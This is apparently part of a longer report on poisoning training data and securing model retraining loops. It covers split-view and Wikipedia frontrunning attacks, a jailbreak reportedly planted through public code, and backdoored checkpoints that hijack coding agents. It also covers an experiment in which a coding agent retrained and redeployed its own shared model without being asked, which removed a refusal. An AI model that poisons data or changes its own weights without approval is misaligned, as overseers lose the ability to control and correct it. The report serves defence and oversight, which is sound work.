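Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Developers who use one download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled, and may get something different from what the compiler saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that some of the domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and put new content at the old addresses, an attack known as split-view poisoning.

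According to NSA's summary of that research, an attacker could often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, or about 70,000 of its roughly 700 million captioned images. That is 280 times the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although the two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable.

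To keep out items that have changed since a dataset was compiled, the compiler can publish a hash of every item, and developers can discard any download that doesn't match. They will lose some good data too, because when a website recompresses its images, the hashes change even though the images look the same. The NSA also advises compilers to download the items again from time to time and review any that have changed.

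A retraining loop has the same weakness if its log stores links instead of the content behind them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page and gives the summary a thumbs-up. If the pipeline fetches the page again a month later to build the training example, the page's owner could have replaced the text by then. Storing the page content that the model received, along with its hash, prevents this.

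In Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before Wikipedia copies it for publication, which happens twice a month at known times. Volunteers may correct the edit within minutes, but the published copy still contains it. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, though they didn't make any such edits.

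Wikipedia could copy its articles in a random order, or freeze edits before the copy for long enough that volunteers can review them. The NSA points out that both defences rely on trusted people noticing the malicious edit, which is harder when the edit looks valid.

A fixed cut-off time in a retraining loop gives attackers a similar opportunity. Suppose a company usually removes abusive ratings within six hours and closes its weekly batch at midnight on Friday. A rating submitted on Friday evening will probably still be in the batch when it closes. If the company closes the batch at a random time each week instead, a rating that survives for six hours has only about a 4% chance of being included. The attacker could submit ratings all week, but that gives the company more chances to notice. A waiting period also works if the pipeline checks again for removed ratings before training.

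These defences don't work for crawled web pages, because there is no trusted list of hashes and nobody reviews the edits. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. An attacker would then have to control many sites, although cheap expired domains make this easier. The rule also discards anything that only one site publishes. If an organisation can't check such data properly, NSA recommends not using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

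Some people openly say they want to poison web data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that began in January 2026 and whose website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The campaign asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The data is code containing logic errors and other bugs.

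That is clear evidence of intent, but not of any effect on a model. When Landymore wrote, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could remove the data. Buggy code might make a model generally worse without creating a backdoor. Clean data helps dilute that kind of damage, so the campaign would probably need many participants. A source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. If so, separating permissions inside those companies may matter more than any control on web data, because an employee who can write to a training set can add poisoned data without relying on a crawler to collect it.

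Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which public text reportedly changed a model. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Showing that the text caused this would require confirming that it was in the training set and that a similar model trained without it didn't behave the same way.

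### Datasets and checkpoints from suppliers

A developer may also start from somebody else's fine-tuning dataset or checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents and lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A backdoored coding agent may already have permission to take harmful actions that a chatbot would usually have to persuade a person to take.

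A developer can quarantine and inspect a supplier's dataset before training on it. If the supplier provides a trained checkpoint instead, any poison has already changed the weights, and the supplier may not share the data responsible. NSA recommends asking suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This is weak assurance, because a supplier who never checked the data could truthfully certify it. Ideally, NSA also wants suppliers to describe their filters and provide test results, which would give a buyer much more information.

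Suppliers can sign checkpoints as well as datasets. OWASP notes that the signature has to cover every file the model needs to run, including its configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A signature on the weights alone would not protect against the backdoored chat template described earlier. Even a complete signature shows only that the buyer received what the supplier signed, which may already contain a backdoor.

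The buyer should test a new coding agent in an isolated environment, without real passwords or access to other systems. This limits the damage during testing but may not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the team doesn't know. If the checkpoint has a backdoor and the team builds a retraining loop on it, every later version starts with the same backdoor, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary clean data may take a long time to remove it.

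### When an agent decides to retrain

So far, engineers have started training runs themselves or scheduled them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent retrained a model on its own initiative. One copy of an open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download) powered the coding agent, and another copy powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

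The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. At first it got none of the test queries right, so any improvement would be easy to measure. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, and the weights, and it could deploy a new model.

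The agent identified the model as the source of the problem and replaced it with a fine-tuned version. Because both roles shared the model, future copies of the agent would also run on the new version.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show what an agent may do with these permissions, but not how often companies grant them.

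Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source. In another test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model. Testing only kelp queries would have missed both changes, since it would have measured only the improvement the agent was trying to make.

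Banerjee and Aarne warn that a future AI agent with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training. Irregular's agent was only trying to fix a fault that its users had reported. A company therefore can't rely on the agent's good intentions, or on instructions that never mention training, to prevent tampering.

An agent that can both train and deploy a model can make a lasting change that nobody approved, even though each task may be a normal part of an engineer's work. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people evaluate and approve the result. A company could separate four permissions: writing training data, starting a training run, saving new weights and switching users to them. A maintenance agent could be allowed to write training data to a quarantined area, but would have to ask for the other permissions. It shouldn't be able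 to edit the release tests, and another copy of the same model shouldn't approve its requests.

Restricting the training tools may not be enough. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit their own weights directly, without a training run. Inspecting datasets would not catch this, because the edit doesn't use one. The company also has to control who can write to the weight files.

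OWASP recommends recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it with the model's current weights before deployment and at each update. The comparison would detect an edit made after approval. It is less useful during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. In a five-hour loop, the approved fingerprint changes about five times a day, so the system that records it needs as much protection as the weights.

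### Which rules are binding

Most of the official advice on poisoned data is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the NSA guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which only encourages organisations to review it. NIST (2025) covers poisoning in AI 100-2, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which it also describes as voluntary. OWASP has no legal authority. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, but companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

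Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is law, covers feedback loops and data poisoning. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it doesn't cover most general chatbots and coding assistants.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Voluntary | The same security for user feedback as for training data, and cleaning before every training run |
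| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Access controls, data cleaning and proof of where data came from, with warnings about their limits |
| OWASP | Voluntary | Protection for training data collected in operation, and version control and restricted access for feedback datasets |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Records of where and when public training data was obtained, and hashes of shared model components |
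| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Measures against harmful feedback loops and, where appropriate, against data poisoning |

A feedback loop, under Article 15, occurs when a system keeps learning after release and its biased outputs influence its later inputs, as when a hiring tool learns from decisions it helped to make. A false rating from a malicious user fits better under the separate requirement on data poisoning, which covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. The article sets no limit on events per contributor and mentions neither user ratings nor sampling.

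The Act's original text applied Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A company should therefore check the latest amended version for the current dates.

NSA lists sampling, along with filtering and normalisation, as a way to clean training data. By sampling, it appears to mean selecting which data to train on, and it recommends no size for an inspection sample. A team could therefore follow this advice by training on a random subset of its log without inspecting any events.

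### How far to trust the guidance

These recommendations mostly reflect expert judgment. Measuring how much signatures or separate permissions reduce the risk would require comparing attacks on similar pipelines with and without them, and companies don't publish the necessary data. The NSA acknowledges part of this problem, saying that prescribing precise methods for filtering web-scale data is currently impractical and calling the work "a best-effort endeavor".

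Some of the advice is better supported than the rest. The mathematics of hashing shows that a hash check detects a changed file, so no field trial is needed. It is unclear how often attackers change files after they have been hashed, rather than submitting bad data through an ordinary account. When a model is retrained on data from the public, far more people can submit bad data than can change hashed files.

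When there are only a few poisoned examples, NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. This advice fits poorly with the experiments described earlier. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only a few poisoned examples, and Clarke and colleagues found that similar clean data could make a backdoor stronger. Both papers came out after the guidance, which is a reason to check official advice against newer results.

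NSA also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attacker. This rule of thumb could mislead a team in both cases. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that attackers could poison a model gradually, and GPT-4o suddenly became flattering in April 2025 without an attacker's involvement.

NIST is more open about the limits of the defences, calling targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and noting that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the training set. It also gives an example from outside the software industry. Systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment often retrain on recent sensor readings because the equipment's normal behaviour changes over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can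 train the detector to ignore them, so that a later attack goes unnoticed.

NIST presents Tay as a chatbot that was updated in real time and poisoned by its users, though this is unclear from the public record. It also describes poisoning as hard in practice because attackers need control over training, while NSA considers poisoning web datasets fairly straightforward. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on who can write to the training set.

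### How many organisations use these controls

There is little good evidence on how widely companies use these controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Poisoning was the attack they most often named as the greatest threat to their business. The sample was small and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current practice. They covered security tools in general, so they do not show how many organisations signed their datasets or separated permissions.

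Catalogues of good practice don't show how many teams follow their recommendations. SE-ML includes automated feedback loops among its 57 engineering practices but leaves that one unranked. Banerjee and Aarne believe companies aren't adopting many of these security measures because of the work they create. That is plausible, since an extra approval delays every release while an attack may never come, but it is their judgement rather than a survey result.

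A useful survey would ask about specific controls, because nearly any company could say that it "secures its training data". It could ask whether one employee can both edit the feedback dataset and release a model, whether the pipeline would reject a batch changed after review, and how long the team would need to find every model trained on one account's events. An auditor could check the last answer by choosing an account at random and timing the search.

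## Measurements of what slower retraining costs

A hash check takes seconds, but human approval, inspection and waiting periods can add hours or days to every retraining run. Meanwhile, users get a model trained on older data. How much this matters depends mainly on how quickly the task changes. The best measurements come from online advertising, where companies can count clicks and a small loss of accuracy costs money.

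### Ads and recommendations

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that predicted whether a user would click on an ad. Handling data freshness well improved the predictions slightly, but much less than adding a useful input, such as the history of the user or the ad.

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested much shorter delays at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained a model on five days of public ad-click data, then simulated two more days in which the model kept learning and users received the new weights at fixed intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. Without any updates it was about 79.4%, so the five-hour schedule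 gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit of the 30-minute schedule.

In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training. That is a far larger gain than in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues don't say how old the batch-trained model was, so the result shows little about how much a few hours' delay would lower AUC.

More recent measurements suggest that even one hour without updates can matter. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model that received no updates for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. The model without updates had a lower average AUC, by 0.19% and 2.24% on two public datasets and by 1.29% on ByteDance's own data. They cite industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by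 0.4% to 2.4%, so any of these losses could be expensive for a company.

The 2.24% loss is hard to reconcile with the earlier simulation, since both used ad-click data from the company Criteo. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues' model already had five days of training, while Yu and colleagues started each round from a first-day checkpoint. A model with less training gains more from each new hour of data, so part of the apparent effect of staleness may come from too little training.

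In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of old weights separately from the effect of old information about users. They froze an ad-ranking model's weights, kept its record of each user's activity up to date, and tested it zero to four days after the last training event. Its advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day on normalised entropy, a measure of the error in predicted click probabilities. The advantage was 0.81% in the main comparison, so at that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, though they did not test a gap that long.

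A six-hour inspection would lower this system's performance by only about 0.01 points, well below the 0.1% change that the test could reliably detect. A 30-day waiting period would have a larger effect. The company fine-tunes the model every day, and the latest training events are still one to two days old when the model makes its predictions.

Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, measured both kinds of ageing at Yandex, a Russian technology company. Their system stores a numerical summary of each user's history and combines it with recent activity when choosing an ad. Five-day-old summaries lowered performance by 0.38 points and six-month-old weights lowered it by 3.40, on a scale where the deployed design improved on the existing system by 11.7.

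They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But they compared summaries that were five days old with weights that were six months old. If both losses grew steadily, the loss was about 0.08 points per day from old summaries and about 0.02 from old weights. Refreshing the summaries might therefore matter more for a delay of a few days. That would help a cautious team, because it can update the information a model has about a user without training on that user's data.

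None of these studies involved a chatbot. Their figures would probably overstate how much delayed retraining would worsen a general chatbot's answers, because grammar and most facts change more slowly than people's interest in particular ads and videos. They could understate the effect on answers about the news.

### When attackers change tactics

Delaying the retraining of an attack detector directly reduces safety, because any attacks the old model misses get through. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested a simple classifier on LUFlow, a set of network traffic records labelled as harmless or malicious. Each test used a stream of 50,000 records whose character changed halfway through. The table shows the average accuracy after the change.

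| How the classifier learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No updates after initial training | 28.7% |
| Retraining on a schedule | 84.4% |
| Small update after every record | About 96% |

The first result is worse than a coin flip. Even with scheduled retraining, the classifier made about four times as many mistakes as it did with continuous updates.

These figures show how bad staleness can get rather than how bad it usually is. Dasari deliberately combined periods with very different traffic and rejected datasets in which an old model did not get consistently worse. The tests also supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction, whereas a security team may need days to learn that a connection was malicious. A system that learns from each record immediately also leaves no time to inspect the record first.

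Further tests used artificial streams of 10,000 records and increased the pipeline's delay from 11 records to 520. The longer delay lowered the accuracy of scheduled retraining by less than one percentage point when the data changed only once, and by 4.9 points when the data switched back and forth every 1,000 records. Attackers who keep changing tactics may gain more from a slow pipeline than those who change once.

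Commercial security systems don't always retrain as fast as they could. *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models* (Moore, 2022) describes weekly retraining at Abnormal, an email security company. In the example configuration, the company trains a spam model on two weeks of email and tests it on the most recent week, which it holds out of training. The new model then runs in shadow mode before it can block anything. Because of the held-out week, the newest training email is at least seven days old at launch and about 14 days old when the next version replaces the model.

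Yan (2020), in *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, suggests testing a model on the latest data and, if it passes, retraining on all the data before release. This removes the week's delay, but the company releases an untested model with an extra week of training data. If that week contains poison, the test can't reveal the effect of training on it. Yan also advises that a stale model is better than a misbehaving one. That makes sense for product rankings, but a stale misuse classifier is also misbehaving if it can't recognise the latest attack.

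### Rapid Response

Chatbot developers have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly, instead of trying to build an unbreakable defence.

When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many variations that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. The developers then fine-tune a separate classifier on these variations and on ordinary prompts, so it learns to block the technique. The chatbot's weights stay the same.

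Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak techniques and three chatbots. After the classifier had learned from one example of each technique and its variations, the techniques' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier hadn't seen fell by a factor of more than 15. Without the variations, the average success rate across the original and altered techniques was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the language model made 1,000 attempts at variations per technique. The classifier also blocked slightly more harmless prompts than before.

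These results show how few examples a defence may need, but they don't measure the harm from each hour of delay. As a rough illustration, suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 100 times an hour and half the attempts succeed. They would succeed 1,200 times a day without an update, and five times a day after a 240-fold reduction. The number of attempts and the initial success rate are assumptions, and real attackers would soon try something else.

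A fast response is not enough if a single harmful reply could do great damage, because developers can respond only after somebody has obtained one. Peng and colleagues expect the method to work better when misuse requires a long series of conversations, or when people try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, such as getting the chatbot to swear.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted Rapid Response in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse of its models, and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods using AI agents. The paper also found that attackers can poison this kind of retraining loop, so a defence that learns quickly from attacks needs protection against poisoned data.

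### Feedback on replies the model no longer gives

Old data causes a different problem in reinforcement learning, even if the world hasn't changed. A reward for a chatbot's reply is most useful to a model that might still write that reply, whereas a record that a user clicked on an ad is still true a week later, whichever model chose the ad.

When a user rewards a 500-token reply and the team then updates the model, the usual correction weights the reward by the new model's probability of writing that reply divided by the old model's. The weight is about 0.007 (0.99⁵⁰⁰) if every token has become 1% less likely, and about 145 (1.01⁵⁰⁰) if every token has become 1% more likely. Small changes per token can therefore leave most old feedback with almost no influence, while a few replies dominate the update. Developers can cap the weights, but this makes the correction less accurate.

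Jackson and colleagues say Cursor uses a five-hour retraining cycle partly to avoid training on feedback from an older model. Feedback on the current version is already so noisy that each update needs a large batch. They warn that feedback from an older version would make learning harder still and could push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. For example, if users complained that an old version wrote too much and the current version is already brief, training on those complaints could make it too brief. Jackson and colleagues don't report how much worse training gets with each hour of delay.

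With a 24-hour waiting period, a five-hour loop would train on feedback from about five versions ago. The team could instead keep the same model in use during the wait and then train on its feedback. The feedback would still come from the current model, but each cycle would take 29 hours, so the team could update the model only about 25 times in 30 days instead of 144.

### How long to wait

A team can weigh the cost of waiting against the damage it prevents. In this example every input is assumed:

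- Each hour of waiting costs 1 unit in staleness.
- With no wait, the expected loss from poisoning is 20 units a cycle, for instance because there is a 2% chance of an attack that costs 1,000 units.
- The share of poison still undetected after *h* hours is e^(−*h*/12), so people find about half of it in the first eight hours.

The total cost of a cycle is then

*h* + 20e^(−*h*/12)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another hour prevents more than 1 unit of expected loss. At first, waiting prevents 20/12, or about 1.7, units of loss an hour. That rate falls to 1 after 12 ln(20/12) hours, or about 6 hours. The total expected loss from delay and poisoning is then 18.1 units, compared with 20 for no wait, a reduction of only 9%. About 60% of the poison still gets into training.

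If the expected loss from poisoning is 10 units instead of 20, the first hour of waiting prevents less than the 1 unit lost to staleness, so waiting is not worthwhile. Let *L* be the expected loss from poisoning without a wait, *c* the hourly loss from staleness, and *T* the detection time, after which about 37% of the poison remains undetected. Waiting is worthwhile only if *L* is greater than *cT*, and the best wait is then *T* ln(*L*/*cT*). The next table keeps *c* at 1 and varies *L* and *T*.

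| Assumed loss without a wait | Assumed detection time | Best wait | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 hours | None | 10 |
| 20 | 12 hours | 6.1 hours | 18.1 |
| 100 | 12 hours | 25.4 hours | 37.4 |
| 20 | 6 hours | 7.2 hours | 13.2 |
| 20 | 24 hours | None | 20 |

With an expected loss of 20 units, halving the detection time saves much more than choosing the best wait does. If detection is very slow, or much of the poison is too subtle for anyone to notice, the team should release at once and work on finding poison sooner. If people would never find half of the poison, waiting prevents only 0.8 units of loss an hour even at the start, so no wait is worthwhile in the original example.

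Ploshkin and colleagues' results over four days fit the assumption that a model's performance declines steadily as it becomes stale, but that assumption fits a misuse classifier badly. Such a classifier may lose almost no performance for weeks and then fail when a new jailbreak spreads. A single fixed wait would be longer than necessary for some updates and too short for others.

### Updating at two speeds

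Some changes are much easier to reverse than a change to a model's weights, so a team can make those first. Yan recommends giving customer service staff a tool that blocks a product from recommendations or promotes it temporarily, with no retraining. OpenAI first responded to the flattering GPT-4o with another such change, a new system prompt.

Fast changes outside the main model can substantially reduce staleness. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter that stops Google Discover, a personalised feed, from showing outdated items. Over a two-year deployment, the filter cut users' reports of stale content by 54.9%. *SCaLRec* (2026) tested recommendation models and compared reusing an old representation of the user with reusing both that representation and an old list of candidates. Accuracy fell faster when the list was old too, which suggests that refreshing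 the list would recover some of the loss even if the representation stayed old.

A chatbot developer could do something similar by updating the documents the chatbot searches, then training on the new information after a longer check. A poisoned document could reach users immediately, but the developer could remove it quickly.

Peng and colleagues also tested text-matching rules written by a language model. After one example of each jailbreak technique, the rules cut the success rate of those techniques by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse than the fine-tuned classifier on altered versions. A team could therefore use rules for the first few hours and the classifier after that, but it would have to maintain both and delete old rules before they block too many legitimate requests.

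Some weights can also be updated more often than others. ByteDance's Monolith updates its embeddings, the numbers that represent individual users and items, every few minutes and the rest of the network once a day. Yu and colleagues trained small patches on the machines that serve recommendations and applied full updates every hour to correct accumulated errors. Their standard version improved AUC by 0.09% to 0.20% over conventional ten-minute updates and used about 2% as much memory as the embedding tables it updated.

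Deleting a separate patch is far easier than undoing a change to the main weights. But these patches learn from the last ten minutes of user activity, so nobody has time to inspect the data. The design doesn't keep poisoned data out, but it can limit how long its effect lasts if the slower update excludes the same data.

A team can also let trusted contributors' data skip the wait, though attackers may buy trusted accounts. If those contributors supply 80% of events and the rest wait 24 hours, the average delay is 4.8 hours. Experience with Monolith suggests that delaying a small share of the data barely reduces model quality. Liu and colleagues estimated that server failures would erase a day of updates for about 15,000 of 15 million users every ten days, and they observed almost no loss of quality under those conditions. The delay disadvantages new users, including speakers of languages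 that the trusted group rarely uses, because the model learns from them last.

Inspection can run in parallel with training. If training takes four hours and inspection takes six, doing both at once reduces the total from ten hours to six. The team needs to hold the model until the batch passes. If 5% of batches fail, the team discards the models trained on them and wastes about 5% of its training computation. The next run should start from an approved model, since otherwise rejecting one batch could mean discarding two models.

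Parallel work is most useful when checks would otherwise make the pipeline slower than its schedule. In Dasari's simulations, a new run couldn't start until the previous one had finished. When runs took 520 steps but were scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other run, so overrunning the schedule by 20 steps halved the number of updates.

In an emergency, a team can release an update quickly but give it an expiry date. A classifier patch against a new jailbreak might go out within an hour and stop working after seven days unless a reviewer approves it. This limits how long a poisoned patch can do harm, but if the reviewers are late, a known jailbreak starts working again. Renewing patches automatically would prevent that, but it would also keep poisoned patches running. The patch also has to stay separate from the main weights, because if later training continues from a patched model,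 the patch's effects can outlast the expiry date.
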